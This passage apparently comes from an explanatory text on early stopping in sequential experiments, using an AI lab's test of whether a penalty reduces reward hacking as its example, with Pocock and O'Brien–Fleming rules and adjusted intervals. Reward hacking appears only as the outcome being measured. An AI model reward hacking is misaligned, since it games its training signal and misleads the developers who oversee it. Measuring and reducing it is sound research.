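Stopping early also exaggerates the estimated effect, because an experiment is more likely to stop when chance has made the difference look large. With a true drop of 15 points, about a quarter of experiments under Pocock's rule would stop at the first look, reporting an average drop of about 25 points. When an experiment continues, later runs dilute a lucky first batch. Averaged over all experiments, the estimated drop is about two points too large with Pocock's rule and one point too large with O'Brien–Fleming's. A fixed design has no such bias if the lab reports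 every result, although its significant results still overstate the effect on average.

The lab can show the uncertainty by calculating its interval with the stopping threshold instead of the usual multiplier. If the first look under Pocock's rule showed a drop of 25 points, that interval would run from about 4 to 46 points. The lab could then say with some confidence that the penalty reduces hacking, but not that the reduction reaches the 15 points that would justify adopting the penalty. If the decision depends on the size of the effect, the lab should keep adding runs until the interval is narrow enough, even after the difference is significant.
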